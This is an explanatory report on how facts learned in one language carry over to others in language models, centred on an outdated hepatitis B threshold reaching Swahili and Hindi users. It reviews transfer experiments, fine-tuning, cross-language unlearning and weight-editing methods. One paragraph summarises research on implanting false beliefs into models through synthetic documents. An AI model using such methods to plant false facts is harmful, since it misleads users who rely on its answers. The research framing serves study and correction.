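In experiments on small models, an English mention of a fact has counted for at most a few percent as much as a mention in the language being tested. If an English mention of the 2024 hepatitis B threshold counted for as much as a Swahili one, the shortage of Swahili text would hardly matter. Large commercial models probably carry over more from English, but there is no published measurement of how much more.

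### How a fact could pass between languages

Each token (a word or piece of a word) has its own list of values in the model, called an embedding, which training adjusts along with the other weights. "Liver" and its Swahili equivalent, "ini", start with unrelated embeddings. If training brings these close together, what the model learns from an English sentence about the liver also affects its predictions in Swahili. Alternatively, the model could store a fact in a form tied to English and in effect translate a Swahili question internally before answering.

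Ordinary training text does little to link English with other languages in a model. Some documents mix languages, and some names, numbers and abbreviations look the same in different languages. For example, "ALT" and "2,000 IU/mL" would probably appear unchanged in a Swahili leaflet. But a model can often predict the next word of a Swahili page without any link to English.

A model can translate well and still fail to use in one language a fact it learned in another. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) found in *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models* that GPT-4 translated between English and four other European languages almost as well as Google Translate. But GPT-4 answered 82% of general-knowledge questions correctly in English, and only 69% when the question and each option appeared in languages picked at random from the five. Part of that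 drop comes from a bias in choosing answers, since models tended to avoid an option in another language when the rest were in English.

### Invented facts in the training text

To measure transfer, researchers need to know how often a fact appears in a model's training data in each language, which is nearly impossible for real facts in trillions of tokens. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* by inventing 2,048 facts, such as "Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks". They used a language model to restate each fact in 200 to 300 short texts per language, written like blog posts, news items or advertisements. They then trained bilingual models from scratch on equal amounts of English and Arabic, with these texts mixed in.

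They divided the facts into 16 groups of 128 and gave each group a different combination of exposures: 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 in English, and 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 in Arabic. Some facts therefore appeared 1,000 times in Arabic and never in English. After training, the models answered five multiple-choice questions about each fact in each language, and the team fitted this equation to the results:

acc_A = α + β_A N_A + β_B N_B

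Here acc_A is a model's accuracy on a fact in language A, and N_A and N_B are the numbers of exposures to that fact in languages A and B. The constant α is the accuracy the equation predicts with no exposures. β_A is the gain in accuracy from one exposure in the language of the question, and β_B is the gain from one exposure in the other language. The transfer score is the ratio of the two gains:

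score = 100 × β_B / β_A

A score of 100% means that an exposure in language B is worth as much as one in language A, and 0% means that it is worth nothing. The published scores are averages of English-to-Arabic and Arabic-to-English transfer.

A model with 360 million weights, trained on English and Arabic, scored 0.9%. In the fitted equation for English questions, 1,000 English exposures add about 49 percentage points of accuracy, compared with about 0.3 for 1,000 Arabic exposures. A similar model trained on English and Russian scored 1.9%. A model with 7 billion weights, trained on about 20 times as much English and Arabic text, scored 5.9%.

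These scores are rough. The 95% interval around the 0.9% runs from −5.5% to 7.4%, which includes the larger model's score, and the team trained only one model for each setting. The equation also assumes that every exposure adds the same amount, but accuracy climbs quickly over the first 300 or so and levels off at around 1,000. A version that allows for this curve fits the data better and gives lower scores, 0.15% for the small model and 0.09% for the large one. Gaber and colleagues prefer the straight-line version because the curved one can't isolate the value of a foreign exposure as cleanly. Both versions show very weak transfer, but it improves with model size only in the straight-line version.

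### Why separate tokens keep facts apart

Arabic differs from English in script, grammar and vocabulary, and any of these could block transfer. To isolate the effect of tokens, Gaber and colleagues trained models on two copies of English. They gave every token in the second copy a new number, so the copies had the same grammar and meanings but no tokens in common. The transfer scores were −2.6% for the small model and −1.5% for the large one, both effectively zero. The models learned similar relationships among the words in each copy but did not match each word with its counterpart in the other.

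Transfer appeared once the team gave the copies partly shared token embeddings. The score rose to 82.7% when matching tokens had half of each embedding in common. It was 59.9% when only the most frequent 2% of tokens were shared, with their full embeddings in common.

For Arabic, the team replaced each word with an English dictionary equivalent but kept the Arabic word order and grammar, so that the model read both languages in English tokens. The score rose from 0.9% to 12.6% in the small model and from 5.9% to 12.5% in the large one. The same method brought the score for Russian to 23.3%. The shared tokens also had to mean the same thing in both languages. When the team shuffled the dictionary, the small model's score for Arabic fell to 3.0%, and spelling Arabic words in Latin letters gave −0.3%.

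Swahili shares the Latin alphabet with English, but this alone may not help transfer much, since most common words differ between the two languages. Drug names, abbreviations and figures keep their form and meaning in Swahili, so a treatment threshold might transfer better from English to Swahili than an invented fact did from English to Arabic. Even with word-by-word translation, transfer was weaker from English to Arabic, the direction that matters more for revised advice, than from Arabic to English. An Arabic exposure was worth 17.9% of an English one for English questions, while an English exposure was worth 7.3% of an Arabic one for Arabic questions.

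A simpler method is to swap some of the words in English training text for their dictionary translations. Sedova, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions*, did this with 90% of the English text for models with 1.3 billion weights. Average scores on commonsense and science questions rose from 38.4% to 39.6% in Hindi and from 43.5% to 44.5% in German, but the Hindi-English model's average in English fell from 57.2% to 53.7%. The method needs only a bilingual dictionary, though the Swahili one had about 4,200 entries, compared with 25,000 for Hindi.

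Gaber and colleagues tried similar swaps with English and Arabic, but the score rose only to 2.2%, which is within the noise. They did not include the invented facts in the swapped text, so a fact may need to appear in mixed-language sentences before it transfers. The tests also differ, because a model can often answer a commonsense question without having learned a specific fact.

### Real facts removed from Persian text

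Facts about real people and places might transfer better than invented ones. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested 500 real facts, such as Albert Einstein's place of death. They took a model with 572 million weights that had learned from English and trained it further on Persian web text from which they had removed those facts. They then tested the model in Persian, giving it one correct answer and four plausible wrong ones for each question. If it chose correctly, it had either learned the fact in English or guessed.

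| Persian training text | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0% |
| Complete | 46.6% |
| Without sentences naming both the subject and the answer | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 32.4% |
| Subject named only in neutral sentences | 28.0% |
| Without a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2% |

Removing the sentences that stated a fact lowered accuracy by less than 7 points, probably because the model could still learn the fact from neighbouring sentences. Removing every mention of the subject lowered accuracy to within about 6 points of that of a model with no Persian training. Removing a similar amount of unrelated text made no difference, so the loss of text was not the cause.

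Some facts still carried over. With every mention of the subject removed, the model got 39.9% of the facts it knew in English right in Persian, compared with 24.4% of those it got wrong in English. Without Persian training, the two figures were almost the same (27.5% and 24.1%), so easier questions alone are unlikely to explain the wider gap. But about 60% of the facts the model could give in English did not carry over.

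Transfer also depended on how often the subject appeared in English. Accuracy was close to chance for subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions and 46 to 51% for those with 100,000 to 10 million. Even on the most common subjects, those with 1 to 10 million English mentions, a model trained on the complete Persian text did better, getting 82% right.

Facts about Persian subjects transferred less often than facts about other subjects (25.0% compared with 41.5%) because English text seldom mentions Persian subjects. Their median count was 284 mentions, compared with 196,000 for other subjects. The 25.0% is imprecise because it is based on only about 24 questions, the ones about Persian subjects that the model could answer in English.

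A medical revision is hard to place on this scale because Oji and colleagues counted mentions of subjects rather than of individual facts. Hepatitis B is a common subject in English, but its 2024 treatment threshold is rarely mentioned. If the frequency of the claim itself also matters, a new recommendation will carry over less well than the old one for as long as it has fewer English mentions.

### Rare facts that carry over

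The strongest evidence that some rare facts transfer comes from a study of OLMo-7B, an open model trained on Dolma, the corpus in which Vladika and colleagues counted Cochrane titles. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on 1,197 facts in 12 languages and counted the documents that named both the subject and the answer of each fact in the language of the question. The chance of a correct answer rose closely with the logarithm of that count (a correlation of 0.93), regardless of language.

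Even so, the model correctly answered many questions about facts that were rare in the language. In the seven languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, the rare facts it got right made up 16 to 28% of all the facts tested. The model's internal representations of the question in English and in the other language were more alike for these facts than for the rare facts it got wrong, which suggests that it was drawing on English.

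Liu and colleagues set a separate cut-off for "rare" in each language, at the document count that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The cut-off was 352 documents for Japanese but 3,485 for Arabic, so a "rare" Arabic fact could have appeared in thousands of Arabic documents. Many of the surprising successes were on questions with few possible answers, such as which continent a place is on, where a guess is often right. In languages that use the Latin alphabet, such as Turkish and Catalan, the successes covered a wider range of facts, including people's citizenship.

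Liu and colleagues observed a finished training run without removing anything from it, so their evidence on causes is weaker than the Persian study's. Both studies conclude that a model learns most facts from text in the language of the question, but they differ on the exceptions. A treatment threshold doesn't closely resemble the facts that transferred best, because it has many plausible values and a model can't easily guess it from the name of the disease.

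### Large models and the ECLeKTic scores

Researchers can't plant or remove facts in the training text of commercial models, so *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) uses facts that are probably well covered in only one language. The team wrote 384 questions about Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, then translated each question into the other 11. One question is who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. Among the questions a model answers correctly in the original language, the transfer score is the share it also answers correctly in another.

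GPT-4o scored 67% and Gemini 2.0 Pro 65%. Two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and OLMo 2 7B, scored only 24% and 17%, although *LiveCLKTBench* (2025) reports 75% and 57% for them. Newer commercial models have improved. Google Research's post about the test, *ECLeKTic*, reports 77% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) reports 78% for Gemini 3 Flash, up from 66% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

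A transfer score of 78% is compatible with an exposure value of 5.9% because ECLeKTic counts questions, while the invented-facts study estimates how much a single exposure counts. If a fact appears 1,000 times in English and never in Swahili, a value of 5.9% makes the English mentions equivalent to 59 Swahili ones, which may be enough for a correct answer. Unlike ECLeKTic's facts, a revised recommendation often has a superseded version in the target language, and the model's answer may then depend on how much each English mention counts.

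Bajpai and colleagues object that the usual transfer score rises when a model simply becomes more accurate. Because a model's answers vary between attempts, one that gets each question right half the time in both languages has a transfer score of only about 50%, even though there is no gap between the languages. To correct for this, they asked each question ten times in each language and estimated how closely success in the other languages followed success in the original one. The usual transfer score was 53.5% for the smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS and 61% for the larger one, while the corrected score was about 82% for both.

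Across 20 models, the corrected ECLeKTic score averaged 79% for languages that share a script and 62% for those that don't. A shared script gave no such advantage on mathematics and academic multiple-choice questions, where reasoning matters more than recalling an obscure fact. Models were still less accurate outside the original language when the answers used familiar digits. About a fifth of ECLeKTic's questions ask for a date, and on a subset with four-digit years as answers, models were right 31% of the time in the original language and 23% in the others.

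The test has limited bearing on English-to-Hindi transfer, and none of its questions are in Swahili. Only 39 of the 384 questions started in English. Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score averaged 60% when Hindi was the target language and 79% when the facts started in Hindi.

Some failures occur even though the fact is in the weights. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) told models to translate a question into English, answer it there and translate the answer back. This raised accuracy on the ECLeKTic benchmark by about 9 points. Reasoning in the language of the question raised it by 6, and letting the model choose a language after considering where the fact came from raised it by 15. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) reports a similar effect for GPT-5, whose score in lower-resource languages rose from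 45.3 to 50.9 when English translations were added.

A Hindi speaker might therefore get more current medical advice by asking a chatbot to work through the question in English first. That would help only if the model gives the current answer in English, and neither study tested revised facts.

### An illustration with two competing thresholds

In an example with invented counts, English training text mentions an old treatment threshold 1,000 times and the new one 1,500 times, while Swahili text mentions the old one 40 times and the new one 10 times. The total for each threshold is its English mentions multiplied by the transfer score, plus its Swahili mentions. With a transfer score of 0.9%, the old threshold's total is 40 + 0.009 × 1,000 = 49.

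| | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| English mentions | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Swahili mentions | 40 | 10 |
| Swahili total, with English weighted at 0.9% | 49 | 23.5 |
| Swahili total, with English weighted at 5.9% | 99 | 98.5 |

At the estimated carryover of 0.9%, the old threshold leads by about two to one in Swahili, although the new one leads in English. The two are almost level in Swahili at 5.9%, and the new threshold leads above 6%. The 95% interval around the estimate includes 6%, so the experiment doesn't establish which answer even a small model would give.

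The example assumes that both claims transfer equally well and that the model gives the answer with the larger total. The Persian results cast doubt on the first assumption, because subjects with more English text carried over better. In the example, that would favour the new threshold, which has more English mentions, but soon after a real revision it would favour the old one. The second assumption may fail if, for instance, the new threshold appears mostly in clear official statements and the old one in passing. Both weights also come from transfer between English and Arabic, averaged over the two directions, so they may not suit Swahili.

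Under these assumptions, local text has a large effect. At the 0.9% weight, 26 more Swahili mentions of the new threshold would put it ahead, compared with more than 2,800 extra English mentions. If Swahili had no text on either threshold, the new one would lead by 13.5 to 9, though both totals are very small. A higher weight helps the new threshold only once English text favours it. If the old threshold still led in both languages, a higher weight would increase its lead.

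### From small models to frontier models

Gaber and colleagues' larger model has 7 billion weights and learned two languages from about 140 billion tokens. The most capable models available learn dozens of languages from far more text, and developers then train them further to follow instructions and reason. These differences could improve transfer in ways that a small bilingual model can't show. Bajpai and colleagues found that reasoning before answering improved transfer on ECLeKTic. Some of that gain may come from the model connecting the languages as it reasons, although the researchers did not see it explicitly translate whole questions.

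Size alone seems to help only up to a point. Goldman and colleagues found that transfer scores in the Qwen 2.5 series rose quickly up to 14 billion weights, then by only about 7 points as the models grew another fivefold. Larger models kept answering more questions correctly, mostly because they recalled more facts in the original language. Scale made no difference to the two copies of English.

Progress over time is also uneven. Bajpai and colleagues split their models into two groups, using a training cutoff of January 2025 as the dividing line. On the academic multiple-choice test, the median corrected score rose from 75% for the older group to 93% for the newer group. On ECLeKTic they found no such improvement, even though Gemini 3 Flash did better than its predecessor. The newest models they tested include Claude Opus 4.7, and more capable ones have come out since.

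An exposure in English probably counts for more in a frontier model than the 0.9% or 5.9% measured in small models. In the example, a modest increase would change the Swahili answer. But current models are weakest at recalling specific facts across scripts, which they must do to answer a question in Hindi about a revised treatment threshold they learned in English.

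## What happens when new facts are added by further training

Developers can update a model without training a new one from scratch. In continued pretraining, the model keeps training to predict the next token, using recent documents such as guidelines and news articles. In fine-tuning, it trains on a smaller set of examples, often questions paired with answers. To save money, many researchers use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of extra ones.

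A model updated only in English can be much less accurate about the new facts in low-resource languages. In one experiment, a model fine-tuned on new facts in English answered 97% of questions about them correctly in English and 19% in Zulu. Much of the research on updating covers only English. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), for example, tests the method on English text and leaves open its effect in other languages.

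A medical revision requires a model to drop old facts as well as learn new ones. *Bring Your Own Knowledge* (2025), a survey of updating methods, describes earlier work that distinguishes between facts a model should keep, drop and learn. After the 2024 hepatitis B revision, a model has to learthe 2,000 IU/mL threshold and drop the 20,000 IU/mL one. Most cross-language experiments test only whether a model learns new facts.

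### One hundred invented facts in 17 languages

The Zulu result comes from *Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models*, in which Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 questions and short answers about a fictional future. One question is how people track their health in 2048, and the answer is "genetic analytics". The team used Google Translate to put the set into 16 other languages, for a total of ten high-resource and seven low-resource languages. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, got almost none of the questions right. The team fine-tuned it on the facts in one language at a time, for 12 passes through the set, and then tested it with reworded questions in every language.

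Before fine-tuning, the same model correctly answered 84% of 50 common-sense questions in Zulu, such as what bees produce, so general weakness in the language can't account for its score of 19%. Trouble translating the answers can't explain all the errors either. Twenty-four of the 100 answers are years, which look the same in both languages, and with only 19 correct answers the model must have missed at least five of them. A treatment threshold is also a number and could fail to carry over in the same way.

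Training in the low-resource language itself worked much better, though more slowly than in a high-resource one. GPT-4o-mini needed about three passes to reach 80% accuracy in high-resource languages and eight in low-resource ones. Its final accuracy was above 90% in high-resource languages and around 80% in low-resource ones. A developer that had Swahili text could therefore correct most Swahili answers by training on it. Machine translation could provide some, as it did in this study, but a translation program that confused fibrosis with cirrhosis would teach the model the 2015 criterion again.

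The wording of the new text also matters. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes experiments that trained models on synthetic documents to implant false facts. Documents that stated the claim consistently and directly worked best, and their apparent credibility mattered much less. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect somewhat. For the hepatitis B threshold, many short Swahili texts that state the new number outright might teach it to a model more effectively than one official document that discusses both the old and new numbers.

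### When the new facts conflict between languages

Wang and colleagues also taught models one answer in a high-resource language and a conflicting answer in a low-resource one. Across all 70 pairings of ten high-resource and seven low-resource languages, the high-resource version prevailed well over half the time. When English was paired with Turkmen, for example, GPT-4o-mini gave the English version in 90% of its Danish answers and in 70% on average across the languages tested.

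If the same happens with medical advice, it helps when a revision appears in English first, as WHO's did. A model that has read the new threshold in English and the old one in Swahili would more often give the new one to somebody asking in Zulu. But if a health ministry revises its advice in Swahili while English pages still carry the old version, the same tendency would make the outdated answer more likely. The experiment didn't test conflicts between two high-resource languages, so it doesn't show whether a model would follow English or Chinese sources where WHO and China disagree.

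The size of the effect is uncertain. Some of the answers barely conflict, such as "nature festivals" and "biodiversity festivals". In the paper's example, the English version has GPT-4o's first answer and the Tamil version has an alternative that GPT-4o wrote afterwards. If the team always assigned them that way, part of the preference for English may be a preference for the more natural answer. The model also met both versions during the same fine-tuning, whereas a real superseded recommendation has usually been in circulation for several years before its replacement appears. The preference may not extend to text that a model reads while answering. *Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that models given two conflicting documents tend to follow the one in the language of the question.

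### Understanding the question and producing the answer

A model can fail to answer a question correctly in Swahili because it doesn't connect the question with the fact, or because it can't express the fact in Swahili. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, distinguished these two causes. They fine-tuned three families of open models on material that included invented author profiles and short stories, in one of 27 languages at a time. They tested the models in 174 combinations of language and script, scoring them from 0 to 1 based on the probability that a model gives to each token of the correct answer.

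| Language of the question | Language of the answer | Average gain from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Trained language | Trained language | 0.82 |
| Another language | Trained language | 0.47 |
| Another language | The same other language | 0.09 |

More than half the gain remained when only the question was in another language, but little remained when the answer was too. The scoring probably exaggerates this drop because it credits only one reference wording, so a correct Swahili answer in other words would score poorly. Results for a threshold such as "2,000 IU/mL" should be closer to the middle row of the table because it needs no translation, although years don't need translation either and some were still missed in Zulu.

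### Real events from after the training cutoff

Invented facts may transfer poorly because they have few connections to anything a model has already learned. *LiveCLKTBench* avoids this by using real films, music videos and sports matches from at least six months after each model's training cutoff. The researchers asked each model for a summary of every item and discarded those it recognised, then used continued pretraining with LoRA to teach it documents about the rest in one language. Finally they asked four-option questions in other languages, such as the final score of a baseball game. The transfer score uses the same formula as ECLeKTic:

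transfer = A / (A + B)

where A is the number of questions the model gets right in both the training language and the test language, and B is the number it gets right only in the training language.

The six models, most with 7 to 9 billion weights, scored between 0.57 (OLMo 2 7B) and 0.75 (Qwen 2.5 7B). Scores were lower for Japanese and Mandarin than for English, French and Spanish, and transfer from English to Japanese was often weaker than from Japanese to English. All five languages are high-resource.

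The transfer score excludes questions that a model gets wrong in the training language. OLMo 2 answered only 22% of questions correctly in both languages, and Gemma 2 9B had the highest share, at 41%. Dividing OLMo 2's 22% by its transfer score suggests that it answered about 39% correctly in the training language, compared with 25% expected from guessing alone. A model that had learned 19% of the answers and guessed the rest would do equally well, and about half of its correct answers would be lucky guesses.

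Guessing also affects the test language. A model with no transfer would still score about 0.25, and more if it made the same good guess in both languages. One question asks for the recurring theme of a pop song and offers "love and longing" as an option. A model might well choose that in any language without having learned anything about the song. Match results are harder to guess, and every model had its lowest transfer score on sport, between 0.47 and 0.64.

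### Why the transfer scores are so far apart

These scores look incompatible with the near-zero transfer that Gaber and colleagues found in models trained from scratch. A newer test gives results between the two. In *Assessing Cross-lingual Knowledge Conductivity in LLMs*, Lasik, Dušek and Lango (2026) invented 400 people with Polish names and gave each a year of birth, a year of death and a home city. They fine-tuned models on questions and answers about everyone in English and about half of the people in a second language. They then asked open-ended questions about the other half in the second language. Accuracy ranged from 8% for Qwen 3 8B in Japanese to 47% for Llama 8B in French.

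| Study | Models | What the score measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaber and colleagues | 360 million and 7 billion weights, trained from scratch | Value of an exposure in the other language relative to one in the language of the question | 0.9% and 5.9% (English and Arabic) |
| Oji and colleagues | English model with 572 million weights, further trained on Persian | Share of facts known in English that are right in Persian, five options | 40% |
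| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned in English | Accuracy without options | 19% (Zulu) |
| Lasik and colleagues | 1 to 8 billion weights, fine-tuned | Accuracy without options | 8 to 47% |
| *LiveCLKTBench* | Mostly 7 to 9 billion weights, continued pretraining | Share of facts right in the training language that are right in another, four options | 57 to 75% |

Part of the gap comes from the different scales. A model with no transfer scores 0% on the measure that Gaber and colleagues use and about 25% on LiveCLKTBench. Answer options mattered in the Persian experiment too, where even the model with no Persian training scored 27.5%. When Oji and colleagues replaced their carefully chosen wrong options with random ones, the model trained on Persian text that excluded the tested subjects improved from 40% to 50%, only because the questions were easier to guess.

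Guessing can't explain the results on questions without answer options, where a model has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the right city and less than a 1 in 100 chance of picking the right birth year. A more likely reason is that these models could use both languages before they were trained on the new facts. Gaber and colleagues' models learned the languages and the facts at the same time, with little to connect the two vocabularies. Existing ability in a language seems to help, at least sometimes. A version of Llama 8B with extra Polish pretraining scored 42% in Polish, compared with 28% for the original. Extra Japanese pretraining raised the score in Japanese from 15% to 19%, but extra Chinese pretraining made no difference. Lasik and colleagues also trained small Llama models on translations and instructions to bring English closer to Polish or Chinese. This improved transfer by more than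 70% in a model with 3 billion weights but did not improve it in one with 1 billion.

Names and scripts probably account for some of the rest. The Polish names stay the same in every language, so a question in Japanese contains the same name as the English training text. On an older test that translates names, the same models scored only 4 to 11%. But translation can't be the whole reason for those low scores, because models translated about 90% of that test's names correctly into French and still got no more than 8% of the French answers right. Script may matter more, since Llama 8B scored 47% in French and 46% in Italian but 27% in Chinese and 15% in Japanese.

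Neither LiveCLKTBench nor Lasik and colleagues' test includes a low-resource language. The 19% in Zulu is therefore a better guide than the 75% on LiveCLKTBench to how well a chatbot will answer an open question in Swahili about advice that its developer added in English. Current frontier models probably do better than GPT-4o-mini did, but nobody seems to have repeated the 17-language experiment on one.

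### Replacing an answer the model already has

None of these experiments replaces an old fact with a new one. GPT-4o-mini had learned no earlier facts about health tracking in 2048, and the baseball game had no earlier score. There seems to be no published experiment in which a model learns an old answer in two languages, is trained on the replacement in one, and is then tested in both. A few studies cover parts of this.

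Wang and colleagues tried to overwrite common-sense answers, for instance by teaching models that water turns to steam in the freezer. After one training pass, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 100% to about 40% in English and from 84% to about 5% in Turkmen. The model lost established answers faster in Turkmen, the low-resource language. That could shorten the lag in such a language once new text in it reaches the model, but a few mistaken pages could introduce errors just as quickly. Some of the drop in accuracy may reflect confusion rather than adoption of the new claim. The training text was in the same language as the questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether an English correction would replace a Turkmen answer.

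Lu and Koehn (2024) corrected false information across languages in *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*. They trained Llama 3 8B on 100 news stories in English, along with versions containing false details in one of nine languages. False details learned in Hausa appeared in 82 of 100 answers in Hausa and in at most 11 in any other language. Lu and Koehn then trained the models to be less likely to produce the false stories while retaining the true ones.

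| Language of the removal training | Effect on false answers in English | Effect on false answers in the language where the model learned them |
|---|---|---|
| English | Fell by 90% | Fell by 55% |
| The language where the model learned them | Rose by 11% | Fell by 97% |
| Half in each | Nearly eliminated | Nearly eliminated |

*(For false details learned in a language other than English.)*

After removal training in English, almost half of the false answers remained in the original language, and further training in English did not reduce them. A tester who checked only in English would have concluded that the correction had worked. By analogy, a model that had learned the old hepatitis B threshold from Swahili pages could keep giving it in Swahili after an English update had corrected its English answers. Training on corrections in both languages would be safer. The analogy is loose because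 the false details were additions to a story, such as hidden messages in a museum's artworks, and the model had to drop them without learning replacements.

An old recommendation has usually spread through several languages by the time it is revised. Skow and colleagues tested something closer to this situation by teaching models the same facts in English, Arabic, Hausa, Hindi, Nepali and Swahili, then training them to forget the facts in three of the six. On average, 40 to 49% of what the training had added remained in the other three languages, depending on the model. That share was about 30% when the forgetting used the best set of three languages and about 60 to 65% when it used the worst. A developer that can translate an update into only a few languages would need to test which ones carry over best to the others.

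Even when training successfully replaces a fact, the model may not apply the new one to the questions patients ask. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B answered only 18% of questions about related facts correctly after fine-tuning on changes that contradict well-known facts, such as moving the United Kingdom to Oceania. Few medical revisions contradict as much of what a model has learned, but they should still change related answers. For example, a model that has learned the 2,000 IU/mL threshold should also recommend treatment for the 36-year-old man with a virus level of 3,000 and raised ALT. For facts that have changed, Zheng and colleagues train models on pairs of answers in which the current answer is preferred and the outdated one can be the rejected answer. This method could target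 outdated medical advice directly, but the evidence on removal suggests that a developer would need pairs in other languages as well as English.

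## Whether a fact edited in one language changes in the others

A developer can use knowledge editing to change a single fact in a model's weights instead of training the model further. In tests on simple facts, edits made in English usually worked for questions in English and often for questions in German, but had little effect in Hindi or Urdu. Repeating the edit in every language works better, and so does giving the model the new fact as text. There seems to be no published study that edits a medical fact in one language and tests it in another.

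### How an edit changes one answer

Each layer of a model updates the list of numbers that represents a token. Researchers treat one part of the layer as a store of keys and values. This part turns the incoming numbers into a key, multiplies the key by a grid of weights called W to get a value, and adds the value to the list. For example, in "The Space Needle is in the centre of", the words "Space Needle" produce a key whose value makes "Seattle" more likely as the next word.

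To find the layers that matter for a fact, researchers corrupt the numbers that represent its subject until the model loses the answer. They then restore the numbers in one place at a time to see where this brings the answer back. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (Sun, Qu and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 100 facts in English, German, Dutch, Spanish, French and Chinese. In all six languages, restoring early layers at the last token of the subject had a strong effect on the answer. But the same layers can hold a different key for each language.

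ROME, an editing method from 2022, records the key k₁ that the subject produces and searches for a value v₁ that would make the new answer likely. It then changes W so that k₁ returns v₁ instead of the old value, Wk₁. The difference between the two values, r₁ = v₁ − Wk₁, is the correction that the edit has to deliver. The new weights are:

Ŵ = W + r₁ (k₁ᵀC⁻¹) / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

The denominator is a number that measures how much the key overlaps with itself. Multiplying Ŵ by k₁ therefore gives Wk₁ + r₁, which is v₁. The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Using its inverse reduces the effect of the change on common keys, so most other answers stay the same.

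Two later methods build on ROME. MEMIT edits many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. AlphaEdit also filters out the part of the change that would affect common keys.

### English edits tested in four other languages

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, applied all three methods to two small open models. One of their datasets, CounterFact, replaces well-known facts with false ones. They count an edit as a success if the model then gives the new answer a higher probability than the original. They also measured how far each edit shifted the balance between the two answers, which the last column below converts into the average factor by which the edit multiplied the ratio of the new answer's probability to the original's. All the edits in the table were made in English, using AlphaEdit on Llama 3.1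 8B.

| Language of the question | Success | Ratio of new to old answer multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| English | 97% | 2,600 |
| German | 90% | 100 |
| Hindi | 59% | 1.3 |
| Chinese | 58% | 1.2 |
| Urdu | 54% | 1.2 |

The success rates make the Hindi and Urdu results look better than they are. A typical edit barely moved the Hindi probabilities, despite a success rate of 59%. An edit counts as a success if the new answer is more probable than the old one, even if a third answer is more probable than both. In many of the Hindi cases, the new answer may already have been more probable than the old one before the edit, for example because the model had never learned the original fact well in Hindi. The team reports no success rate for the unedited model.

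Editing directly in Hindi had only a slightly larger effect, multiplying the ratio by 2.3. The weak carryover is probably not due to a poor choice of layers, because the team chose the group of layers that gave the largest average shift in the four other languages.

In Gemma 3 4B, the other model, AlphaEdit's English edits shifted answers strongly in every language, including Hindi and Urdu. But edits made in Urdu shifted the model's English answers far more than its Urdu ones. A correction that carried a fact from one language to another should have its largest effect in the language of the edit, so these edits may have disturbed the model's preferences more generally, and the findings may not contradict the earlier results.

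### Why an English correction misses the Hindi question

A Hindi question about the same fact produces its own key, k₂, and needs its own value, v₂. The team found v₂ by preparing the same edit in Hindi. The correction that Hindi needs is r₂ = v₂ − Wk₂. The correction that it gets from the English edit comes from multiplying the new weights by the Hindi key:

Ŵk₂ = Wk₂ + αr₁, where α = (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂) / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

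The number α is the share of the English correction that reaches the Hindi question. It is 1 if the two keys are the same and 0 if they have no overlap. Subtracting what Hindi gets from what it needs leaves the gap:

g = v₂ − Ŵk₂ = r₂ − αr₁

The Hindi correction r₂ can point partly in the same direction as the English one and partly at right angles to it. Writing it as r₂ = γr₁ + r⊥, where r⊥ is the part at right angles, splits the gap in two:

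g = (γ − α)r₁ + r⊥

|g|² / |r₁|² = (γ − α)² + |r⊥|² / |r₁|²

The parallel part, (γ − α)r₁, is how far the English edit undershoots or overshoots in a useful direction. The orthogonal part, r⊥, is the change required in Hindi that is missing from the English correction, so rescaling that correction can't supply it.

This simplified example leaves out C and uses keys with two numbers, whereas a real key has thousands. The English key is (1, 0) and the Hindi key is (0.05, 1), so their overlap gives α = 0.05. If the English correction is (10, 0) and the correction required for the Hindi question is (2, 9), the English edit delivers 0.05 × (10, 0) = (0.5, 0). The gap is (1.5, 9), with a length of about 9.1. Raising α to 0.2 would deliver (2, 0) and remove the parallel error, but a gap of 9 would remain. Raising α to 1 would deliver the whole English correction and overshoot, leaving a gap of (−8,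 9), with a length of about 12.

In Llama 3.1 8B, α peaked at about 0.4 for German and stayed below 0.08 for Hindi and Urdu in every layer. At the layer where the team made its ROME edits, the orthogonal part was about 0.9 times as long as the English correction in all four languages. By the team's reported averages, the orthogonal part makes up 93 to 96% of the squared gap.

The orthogonal part is the largest part of the gap, and Verma and colleagues conclude that it is the main obstacle. But it doesn't explain why German does so much better than Hindi, because it is about the same size in both (0.91 and 0.90). The two languages differ much more in α. Rewording the question in English also gave a large orthogonal part, 0.72 for a set of 21 facts, compared with 0.83 for German and 0.94 for Hindi. Yet edits often survive rewording. In tests by Sun and colleagues, AlphaEdit scored 80% on the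 edited questions and 76% on reworded ones.

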